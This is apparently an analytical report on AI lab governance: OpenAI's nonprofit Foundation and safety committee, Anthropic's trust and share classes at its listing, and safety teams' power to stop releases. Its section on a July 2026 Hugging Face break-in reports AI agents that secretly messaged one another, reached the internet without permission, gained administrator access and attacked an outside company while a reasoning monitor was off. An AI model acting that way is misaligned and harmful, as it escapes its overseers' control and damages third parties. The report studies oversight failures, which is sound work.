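The case for leaving is strongest for someone who makes models more capable. Coxon's job was to help train them. If he is hard to replace, the lab moves slightly slower without him, and no safety work stops. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Someone who believes their work might help kill everyone also has a simple moral reason to stop, even if a colleague replaces them right away.

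Leaving can also make a warning more believable, because someone who gives up shares to call a technology dangerous shows that the belief matters more to her than the money. She no longer needs her employer's permission to speak to journalists, judges or legislators. But she still can't reveal trade secrets, and what she knows goes out of date quickly.

For a safety researcher, the case for staying is stronger. If she leaves the hypothetical lab, there is a 90% chance that someone less concerned will replace her. People inside OpenAI had to run the tests that led it to shelve Astra's launch, and report the result honestly. Hubinger and Marks also showed that senior staff can support a public warning without resigning first.

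Staying also keeps an employee's options open, because she can resign next year but probably can't come back. But this argument will be just as strong next year, when she will have more unvested shares and closer friends at work. To avoid putting off the decision indefinitely, she could write down now what would make her resign, such as a release after a failed safety test or an order to soften a report, and give the list to someone outside the company. If several colleagues made the same list, they could credibly threaten to leave together, which would put much more pressure on management than a series of farewell posts.

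Where people go next can matter as much as whether they leave. Leike joined Anthropic, where he could continue his alignment research, but his move also strengthened OpenAI's main rival. Sutskever founded another AI company. Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman, founded Thinking Machines with other former OpenAI staff, including Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as head of safety systems. Each new lab may be more careful than OpenAI, but it also needs investors, computers and something to sell, and it adds to the competitive pressure on other labs.

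Anthropic is the most important example. Its defenders can say that it gave safety researchers a well-funded place to work and that it refused the Pentagon's terms when its rivals accepted them. But it also became a second very strong lab in the race with OpenAI, and either company can now cite the other to explain why it cannot slow down alone. Coxon resigned from Anthropic less than six years after its founders left OpenAI, because he thought it was racing too.

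## How OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its power since 2025

Former employees helped keep OpenAI's nonprofit in charge of the company, and it has now operated under its new terms for a year. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was the kind of event its directors should act on. Outsiders know what the directors have done mainly from a day of testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's reports on the break-in, and critics who monitor the deal that set the new terms.

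### The terms of October 2025

The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring. California's supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everybody. OpenAI accepted California's terms on 27 October 2025 in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice announced very similar conditions the next day in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

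The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N. As long as it keeps them, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or to create other shares that vote on directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to lose its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can use those three weeks to investigate at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but cannot veto the decision. Only OpenAI and California are parties to the memorandum, so an employee who thinks the company has broken it can complain to the attorney general but probably cannot sue.

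Under the California Attorney General's terms, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. In the earlier hypothetical release, directors who followed this rule would ignore the $3 billion in earnings but could still count the good the model might do. They could also argue that humanity would suffer if a less careful rival got ahead, so the rule doesn't remove lab employees' main reason for racing.

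The rule also applies only to decisions that directors treat as safety issues. Launch dates and monitoring budgets are partly commercial matters. The campaign Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published how it decides which decisions count as safety issues.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow it. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

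The memorandum specifically mentions halting releases. The approval right may extend to training runs and internal tests, but outsiders can't check without seeing the contract.

### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the old structure, OpenAI capped what investors could earn. Microsoft's share of the profits could not exceed 100 times its first $1 billion investment, according to *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*. If that investment had earned $150 billion, Microsoft would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received the rest. Without the cap, Microsoft would keep it all. The difference matters most if AI becomes so profitable that its owners end up with a large part of the world's wealth.

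Investors had pushed for the change. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business and removed its cap on profits.

In exchange for giving up the cap, the Foundation got ordinary shares, which then made up 26% of the company, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so if it issued no new shares, it would have to be worth more than $5 trillion for the Foundation to get more. The right partly replaces the cap if OpenAI becomes that valuable, which is when the cap would have mattered most.

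The Foundation's share of OpenAI's equity has probably fallen since. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation now owns about 22% if everything OpenAI raised in March 2026 came from new shares. The Foundation's power over directors comes from the Class N shares and doesn't shrink when the company sells ordinary ones, so Ebrahim is mistaken in arguing that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control by keeping only about a quarter of the equity.

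The nonprofit did lose control in another way, because it can no longer put the mission first in every decision. On matters other than safety and security, such as prices and partnerships, the company's directors now weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. The Not For Private Gain coalition seems right to conclude, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), that the result was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose but substantially better than the plan the former employees had opposed.

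### The word "safely"

In its tax filing for 2022, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, submitted in late 2025, it gave the mission only as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Ebrahim, who noticed the change, reads it as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. Gioino counted six changes to the mission statement in nine years.

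The change is weaker evidence than it looks, because a charity's mission is defined in its certificate of incorporation and not in the description it gives in a tax filing. Under the memorandum, that definition stays the same. OpenAI also used nearly the same words as the shorter sentence in its 2018 charter. The Delaware Department of Justice still describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of the technology, which would help an attorney general who took OpenAI to court.

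Still, the wording matters somewhat in practice, because directors must judge safety questions by the mission alone. An OpenAI director who believes that humanity benefits most from getting AI quickly could argue that a fast release serves the mission. That would be harder if the mission mentioned safety. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the mission statements of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which both promise to develop AI "responsibly".

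### Two delays and no pushback

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's suit on 12 May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that on many other occasions the committee had delayed models by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter testified to this under oath, and it's more than outsiders know about any other lab's board. But he was describing his own committee's record, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The committee has existed since 2024, so one or both requests may have come before the restructuring.

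The lack of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything expensive. Suppose a new model would add 10% to OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year. A week's delay would then cost about $100 million, and three months would cost $1.25 billion. If Kolter's committee asked for a week, management had little reason to fight it. By contrast, the directors met a great deal of pushback in 2023, when they made a decision that threatened everyone's shares.

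Six days after Kolter testified, the jury ruled against Musk, and the restructuring stayed in place. The verdict is weak evidence of how well the committee supervises the business, because Musk's complaint was not about that. It leaves the two attorneys general as the outsiders best placed to enforce the restructuring terms.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The July break-in tested whether information about a danger would reach the committee in time. It began during training in May, when some agents (copies of a model that each work on a task alone) found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server. By late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using this message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

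On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found that agents in a cybersecurity test were using the server to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required", according to OpenAI's technical report. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. Investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities it had found and rebuilt the server. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents had regained access to the internet.

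About 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI connected its models to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

OpenAI says the June advice came from on-call staff but doesn't say who approved the July restart. The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signals. So the people deciding how to respond were not the ones who had seen the worrying behaviour, and neither group included the committee, as far as outsiders can tell.

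OpenAI had also run these tests without its monitoring software, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It calculates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident, but it had removed some of them to measure what the models could do. There are good reasons to test a model that way, but doing it without the monitor was a safety decision of the kind the committee oversees. The public doesn't know whether the committee knew the monitor was off.

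OpenAI's account mentions the committee only afterwards. In July a spokesperson promised a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The technical report places the investigation and repairs under OpenAI's usual safety governance and describes the committee's role in one general sentence.

The committee may never have received a warning, so none of this shows that it ignored one. Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see would not have helped if those directors knew nothing either. His clearest power, halting a release, did not apply because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

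OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. Under these rules, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. That requirement would probably have changed what happened on 27 June. The published description covers researchers, security engineers and incident teams, but doesn't mention a point at which someone must tell the committee.

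### The same people on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, who joined on 9 September 2026. OpenAI defends the overlap in its description of its structure, saying that it wants the mission and commercial success to advance together and that separate boards would risk "fragmented governance".

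Having the same directors on both boards has some advantages. Directors who attend the company's meetings know more about it than an isolated nonprofit board would, and the 2023 board suffered from knowing too little. The directors of both bodies must also put the mission first on safety questions. But someone has to decide whether a question concerns safety, and the overlap harms that judgment. If a director had approved a launch plan for the company, she could object to it as a Foundation director only by admitting that she had treated a safety question as a commercial one.

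The memorandum addresses this with annual training for directors who serve on both boards, given partly by the company's own compliance chief. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when a reporter asked in October 2025 for more details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

Some directors have business ties as well. In September, Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors at the time as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run the banks Nubank and BNY, which are OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published for the deal's first anniversary, reports that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes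 in Cerebras, a supplier, when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it. Being a customer is a milder conflict than owning shares in a supplier, because a bank that relies on OpenAI has reason to want safe models. The company's board decides which of its own directors count as independent.

D'Angelo's interests matter here because he joined the safety committee when it was created, with Taylor as chair (OpenAI, 2024). The Decoder reported that Altman and Taylor were no longer on the committee when OpenAI made it more independent later that year. Its members were then Kolter, D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. If all four still serve, Christiano is the fifth member, and three of the five also sit on the company's board.

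### Paul Christiano's appointment

The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to appoint a second director who served only on its own board. The Foundation named Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move, since OpenAI was being criticized over the break-in.

The critics are right about the numbers. OpenAI had also said that an existing director would move to the Foundation's board alone, which would have reduced the number of directors on both boards from nine to eight. It instead met Delaware's requirement by adding a new person, which left all nine in place.

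The choice of person is harder to dismiss. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and has tested frontier models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". A company that wanted a quiet committee had easier candidates. He joined the safety committee too, and attends the company's board without a vote. (He keeps his role as a government adviser, where he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.)

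Two votes are four short of a majority on the Foundation's 11-member board but only one short on the five-member committee. Christiano can also judge a technical report himself, which matters a lot if the committee has no staff to do it.

### A committee without known staff

Kolter also runs a university department, and the other committee members are part-time too. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time helping them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for its grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive by September.

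Taylor's testimony in Musk's suit supports the same conclusion. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The question was about research, which the nonprofit doesn't have to do itself to supervise the company, but it does need people who can read hundreds of pages of test results and notice what is missing.

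The memorandum requires the company to lend the Foundation staff and technology free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. So if the committee lacks staff, the company's refusal is probably not the main obstacle. The directors either think they can manage without staff or have made arrangements that nobody has announced. Borrowed employees would still return to jobs at the company they had been checking, so it would be better for the Foundation to employ a few permanent staff of its own.

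The four organisations that began assessing OpenAI's models on site in November (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) could also help. OpenAI says the plan for their pilot covers discussions with employees and a way of settling disputes. If the assessors reported to the committee as well as to management, the committee could learn of a problem without executives having to recognise it first, which might have changed the outcome in June.

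### The annual report and the listing

The company must publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain found none in September, and none seems to have appeared since. A delay of a few weeks would be minor, but the report is the only regular public document the memorandum requires, and the company would have to explain in it a year that included the break-in.

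OpenAI has kept much else private, including the contract that gives the committee its approval right and the 2024 board resolution that defines its authority. The coalition therefore had to mark many of the commitments "presumed compliant". The good reasons for keeping some safety discussions secret, particularly those about security holes, don't apply to a contract about who may approve what.

A stock market listing could change this. OpenAI made a preliminary filing in June, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), and in August its finance chief told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control, because new shareholders would get no vote on directors unless the Foundation agreed. The committee's approval right is less secure, because it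 comes from a contract that the company and the Foundation could amend. They would have to notify California before materially reducing the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require the state's consent.

OpenAI's prospectus would probably have to describe both arrangements, because investors will want to know who can stop the company from selling its main product. The public might then learn from the prospectus what powers the committee has.

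### Signs of an active board

Counting vetoes is a poor way to measure the committee's strength. A weak committee would halt very little, but a strong one might also rarely have to halt anything, because staff who expect hard questions may run extra tests or postpone a model before the committee meets. Kolter's remark about requests for more data is consistent with either a committee that staff prepare for or one that asks routine questions late in the process.

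A long delay that management had opposed would be much stronger evidence that the committee is active than a long list of reviews without conflict. Some invented percentages show why. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking that an active committee and a passive one are equally likely. If 80% of active committees and 40% of passive ones would by now have made two formal requests for delay, Kolter's testimony raises the chance that this one is active to 67%. A long delay over management's opposition would be rarer in both cases, perhaps 30% and 3%, so learning of one would instead raise the chance to 91%.

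It would also help to know when the committee learned of each event. An active committee would have heard about the message board in late May or soon after 27 June, or would have demanded to know in July why it had not. On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned training run was on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The run restarted two days later, according to Not For Private Gain. The committee was doing its job if it saw that evidence and set conditions for the restart, but its approval right means very little in practice if it read about the restart afterwards. Similarly, either the committee or management could have acted first when OpenAI shelved a version of Astra in October.

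OpenAI could publish all of these dates without revealing any security flaws. California's attorney general, who is now suing the company and the Foundation over the break-in, could also ask for them in regular meetings. The memorandum requires senior company staff to meet with his office every quarter and members of a Foundation board committee to do so twice a year.

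## Anthropic's trust, its founders' share and its stock market listing

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release itself, whereas Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mainly by choosing most of the directors, who have that power. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that under the prospectus the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who want to stop a model have to persuade the directors or replace them, except where the company's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the trustees' approval.

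### How the trust came to choose most directors

In 2021, Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust, then called a committee, into its investment documents, and it spent the next two years reworking it. When Anthropic published the design in 2023, it called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the design to others. The company's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. It expected them to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and concentrate on extreme events. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if testing meant reaching the market second.

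The trustees now fill vacancies among themselves by majority vote and can serve any number of one-year terms, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Before appointing a new trustee, they must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. Its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such a committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls most board seats, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. This exemption allows Daniela Amodei to serve on the committee.

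Anthropic must also warn the trust before it takes certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the company's charter: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The warning gives the trust time to act through the directors it has chosen. Neither example covers ordinary product releases, where caution most often costs money.

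In early 2024 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and this was due to rise to two that July and three that November, according to a passage quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The board has since grown to seven, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four. Its appointees apparently first formed a majority on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. If the 2024 schedule held, the trust had been entitled to a majority for about 17 months before its appointees formed one.

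### The empty seat

The majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and by 7 October the trust had not replaced him.

That left six directors. The trust had chosen Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, the common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter.

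A single vacancy moved control of the board from the trust's appointees to the chief executive's side. If the trust's appointees had wanted to delay a profitable model and the other directors had wanted to release it, a full board of seven would have voted four to three for delay. With one of the trust's seats empty, the vote would have been tied at three to three, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided.

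Directors don't always vote with whoever appointed them, and Amodei might have used his casting vote for the delay. Outsiders don't know of any tied vote. But the seat, which only the trust could fill, stayed empty through a summer that included the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's preparations for its listing. Suitable candidates may be scarce, since a good director must understand the industry without having a stake in a competitor. Still, if the trustees thought they might need their majority at short notice, they had a strong reason to fill the seat quickly.

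Zinner reports that one of the trust's four board seats now needs an additional approval. If that approval were refused, the trust would again have only three of the seven directors.

### Five classes of shares

*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range it first suggested. The public could buy only one of the company's five classes of shares. Lichtenberg and Anthropic's prospectus describe these classes as follows.

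| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
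| T (one share) | The trust | Elects most of the directors | No |

The founders needed a special share because they own so little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Dario Amodei held only about 2% before the listing. With the Class F share, the founders win an ordinary shareholder vote by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A share is voted against them. Issuing more shares doesn't change those percentages. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

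Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes, and so can win any general vote. At the listing price, four founders together owned about 5% of Anthropic. They would keep that power after giving away most of their wealth, as they have pledged to do. If no majority of the founders can agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes, so a proposal that 60% of Class A votes supported would pass by 60% to 40%.

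Dario Amodei can also vote the stock of two charities, which have given him permanent authority to do so, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Those votes would matter most if the founders were split, because the Class A vote would then decide the outcome.

The founders still cannot choose the whole board. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust's Class T share elects the other four. If the trust's four directors voted to delay a model and the founders' three voted to release it, the founders could not use their 50.1% to replace any of the four.

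Outside investors lost the most influence in the listing. Anthropic had created Razavi's board seat in 2023 for investors to fill, so that their views would always be represented. The founders can now outvote everyone else for all three seats that the trust doesn't control, so they have in effect taken over the investors' seat.

The founders' share ends once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect those three directors. But the board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer might have to wait up to three years to replace all three directors. The trust's share has no expiry date, so if the founders leave and nobody changes the rules, the trust will be the most powerful body in the company.

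### Employees' votes and the power to overrule the trust

The lawyers who designed the trust wanted it to be hard to dismantle but possible to correct. Morley and colleagues describe several ways to change it. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. This limit kept the trustees from rewriting their own rules with the help of directors they had appointed. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and made the required majority rise as the trust gained board seats.

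By November 2025 that majority was 85% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. A second route needed 75% of the founders' voting stock. A minority large enough to block the first route could not necessarily block the second.

The charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 gave shareholders no way to override the trust. loops concluded that any such power had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was still secret, and urged Anthropic to publish it. Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus the following month.

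The listing gave employees a formal part in these decisions. Their Class E shares carry votes on what Popular AI calls "specified protections". Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose these shares. People who have moved to OpenAI therefore can't help overrule a trust that is trying to slow Anthropic.

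This is a large change from 2024, when critics worried that investors could override the trust. Investors can no longer reach a majority of the general vote without the founders, let alone 85%. If the old threshold applied to the new shares, the founders would start with 50.1% and need about 70% of the Class A votes to reach 85%. Involving employees instead means that mostly insiders can overrule the trust. They know far more than a pension fund about what a model can do, but they also have much more of their wealth in the company.

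How well this protects the trust depends on how many employees must agree. Suppose each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees had one vote. If a simple majority were enough, 2,651 employees and the founders could overrule the trust. If 85% had to agree, 796 employees could block this by voting no. About 550 people at Anthropic had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter their chief executive supported, by the evening of its launch. Even under the 85% rule, those signers would be too few to protect the trust by themselves.

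Anthropic's employees would also be voting on their own wealth. If a delay took 10% off the share price, the average employee who isn't a founder would lose about $1.75 million. OpenAI's staff had no official vote in 2023, but they sided with their chief executive when a share sale was at risk. Anthropic has given its staff a legal right to vote, which they could use in a similar way.

But a formal vote could also help the trust if it were secret. Unlike the holdouts from OpenAI's 2023 letter, an employee who agreed with the trustees could then support them without her manager knowing. Anthropic could make the trust harder to overrule by keeping employees' votes secret and giving the trustees a few weeks to make their case before the vote.

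### What the trustees have done

Most of the trust's known decisions are appointments. It chose Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as directors, and it has replaced nearly all its own members. The only one of the five original trustees who remains is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty.

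Trustees have sometimes left quickly. In January Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust. By October he was no longer on it. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half of the sitting trustees had served for less than five months when Anthropic filed its prospectus. New trustees can ask good questions, but they have little experience in judging which of the answers they get are unreliable.

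The trust also reportedly advised Anthropic on limiting the release of its Mythos model, which is the closest thing in its public record to an intervention on safety. This shows that trustees discussed a particular model, which choosing directors doesn't require. But the company made the decision, and management may have wanted to limit the release anyway. The advice would be much better evidence of the trust's influence if Anthropic had first planned a wider release and then changed its mind.

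Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both. If they learn about a dangerous model early enough, they are probably the trust's best means of influencing its release, because directors can question managers and call for a board vote. But board committees ordinarily get their information from the executives who want to ship the product, and the two directors hold only two of the board's seven votes.

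### What Anthropic told investors, and what it owes

Anthropic warned in its prospectus of catastrophic and existential risks, but Mowshowitz thinks it played them down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems of controlling AI as routine. He also thinks the company understated how much it would pay for safety because it wanted to claim a grand mission and still sound like a normal business. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic added more text on AI safety when it amended the filing in early November.

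The wording could matter in a later dispute. Investors who were warned only vaguely that Anthropic may hold back its best model for months may feel misled if it does, and directors who remember this may hesitate to hold a model back. A blunt warning might have lowered the share price on the first day, but it would have left investors little reason to complain and made caution easier to defend later.

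Investors bought the shares even though they got almost no control. The stock closed at $88.91 on its second day of trading, 7% above the offer price. Special voting shares are common, and Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares. A trust that picks most of the board is much rarer. Buyers may have accepted the risk that the trust would delay a profitable model, or they may have assumed it never would, and we can't tell which from the price alone.

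Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private sale, which makes a delay easier to afford. A delay that cost $3 billion would use less than 3% of that money.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the same rate. The company can meet these commitments only if it grows very quickly or keeps raising money, and directors know this when they discuss a release. The trust had a majority on the board for only a few weeks in the months before the listing, so it probably had limited influence over how much the company committed to spend.

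Suppliers are another possible source of pressure on the company. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares don't let them vote on its directors. Their contracts may matter more. Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets that Anthropic has not disclosed, and about $10 billion of that funding was still to come after the listing. A delay that hurt sales might therefore also postpone money from Google. Zinner points out that there is no evidence that any supplier has used its contract to pressure the company.

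### A disinterested check with few AI specialists

The best argument for the trust is that its members, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, lose nothing if caution lowers the share price. They can elect directors and remove the ones they have appointed, and neither public shareholders nor the founders, with their 50.1%, can stop them in an ordinary vote. No other frontier lab has given so much power over its board to people without a financial stake in the company.

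Mowshowitz accepts that the trust looks like a good governance body but says it is not an AI safety body. Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted expertise in AI safety among the trustees, and Paul Christiano provided it while he was a trustee. But none of the four trustees in October 2026 had made a career in AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's view. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, includes both Christiano and a professor of machine learning.

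Broad experience is useful too. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, when many experts had underestimated a danger that their own institutions were creating. Narasimhan runs a company that has to show regulators that a drug is safe before selling it. People like this may be better than a specialist at noticing when an organisation is fooling itself. They can also ask outside experts to review a technical report, but they first have to recognise that it needs a second opinion, and an executive who wants to release a product has little reason to tell them so.

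The other weakness, that founders and staff together can overrule the trust, matters more in some disputes than others. If investors want a faster release and the founders don't, the trust and the founders can easily resist them. If the founders want to release a model and much of the staff is worried, the trust has a good chance of prevailing, because the founders can't overrule it alone. The trust is weakest when founders and staff both believe that Anthropic must release a model before a less careful rival does. Many of them already believe this, and someone without shares would be most useful in that situation.

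Trustees who expect such a dispute could prepare by filling both kinds of vacancy quickly, hiring a technical adviser who reports only to them, and agreeing with the board on what they will see before each major release. They could also tell employees in advance what kind of test result would lead them to intervene. OpenAI's directors gave staff almost no reasons for firing Sam Altman in 2023 and lost their support within a weekend. Anthropic's trustees would be asking employees to give up far more money, so they would need to earn employees' trust before the vote.

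## Whether safety teams can stop a release or a training run

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee can act only on dangers they hear about. The employees who test the models see worrying results first, so they could respond fastest if they had the power to stop a release or training run themselves. But a company can truthfully say its safety team reviews every release even if the team only writes a memo that nobody has to answer.

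### Six questions about stopping power

Six questions help to tell a veto from a memo.

1. Who holds the power?
2. Which decisions does it cover?
3. What happens if the holder says nothing?
4. Who can overrule the holder?
5. What may the holder see?
6. Who controls the holder's job and budget?

A model can do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, though releases get the most attention. Someone with power over training runs and internal tests can step in before the company has spent most of the money and announced a launch date.

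Whether a reviewer's silence counts as consent matters because reviewers are busy. Suppose a lab makes 20 releases a year and its reviewers don't get to two of them in time. If silence counts as consent, those two models go out unreviewed, whereas requiring a signature for every release would delay them and give management a reason to hire more reviewers.

Whoever controls a safety team's jobs and budget can undo its other protections. A safety lead with a written veto may lose half her staff the year after she uses it. Independence isn't enough either, since a director whom nobody can dismiss still cannot stop a release if she hears about the model a week after its launch.

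### What the companies' rules say

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose third version came out in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, an argument backed by test results that the remaining risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company must find the safety case adequate before general release.

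The table applies the six questions to that document, to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and restructuring terms, and to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It splits the question of who holds the power into who advises and who decides.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who only advises? | Testing staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Testing staff and outside reviewers | Testing staff |
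| Who decides? | The chief executive, unless the Safety and Security Committee or the board steps in | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy; some decisions also need the board and the trust | A governance body of senior staff |
| Which decisions? | Releases, and development at the Critical level | Mainly releases | Releases of models at a critical level, and some large internal uses |
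| What does silence do? | The advisers' silence blocks nothing, and the committee's silence lets a release go ahead | Silence from the board or trust blocks only the decisions that need their approval | A model at a critical level stays unreleased |
| Who can overrule? | The board can reverse the chief executive | The board can overrule executives; founders and staff together can overrule the trust | Google's leaders |
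| What do they see? | Advisers get the test reports, and the committee can ask for them | Executives and directors get risk reports, and the trust gets regular briefings | The safety case |
| Who controls jobs and budget? | The chief executive, except for the committee | The chief executive, except for the trust | Google's leaders |

At all three companies, the people who test the models advise the executives who make the decisions. Google DeepMind has the strictest default on paper, because a model at a critical level can't be released until somebody approves it. But the people who approve it work for the company that wants to sell it, and Google has published much less than OpenAI about times it held a model back.

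Whoever decides whether to proceed also interprets the safety rules. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. According to Not For Private Gain, a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim. A safety researcher who agreed with the critics would have had no vote.

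### Computing promises and dissolved teams

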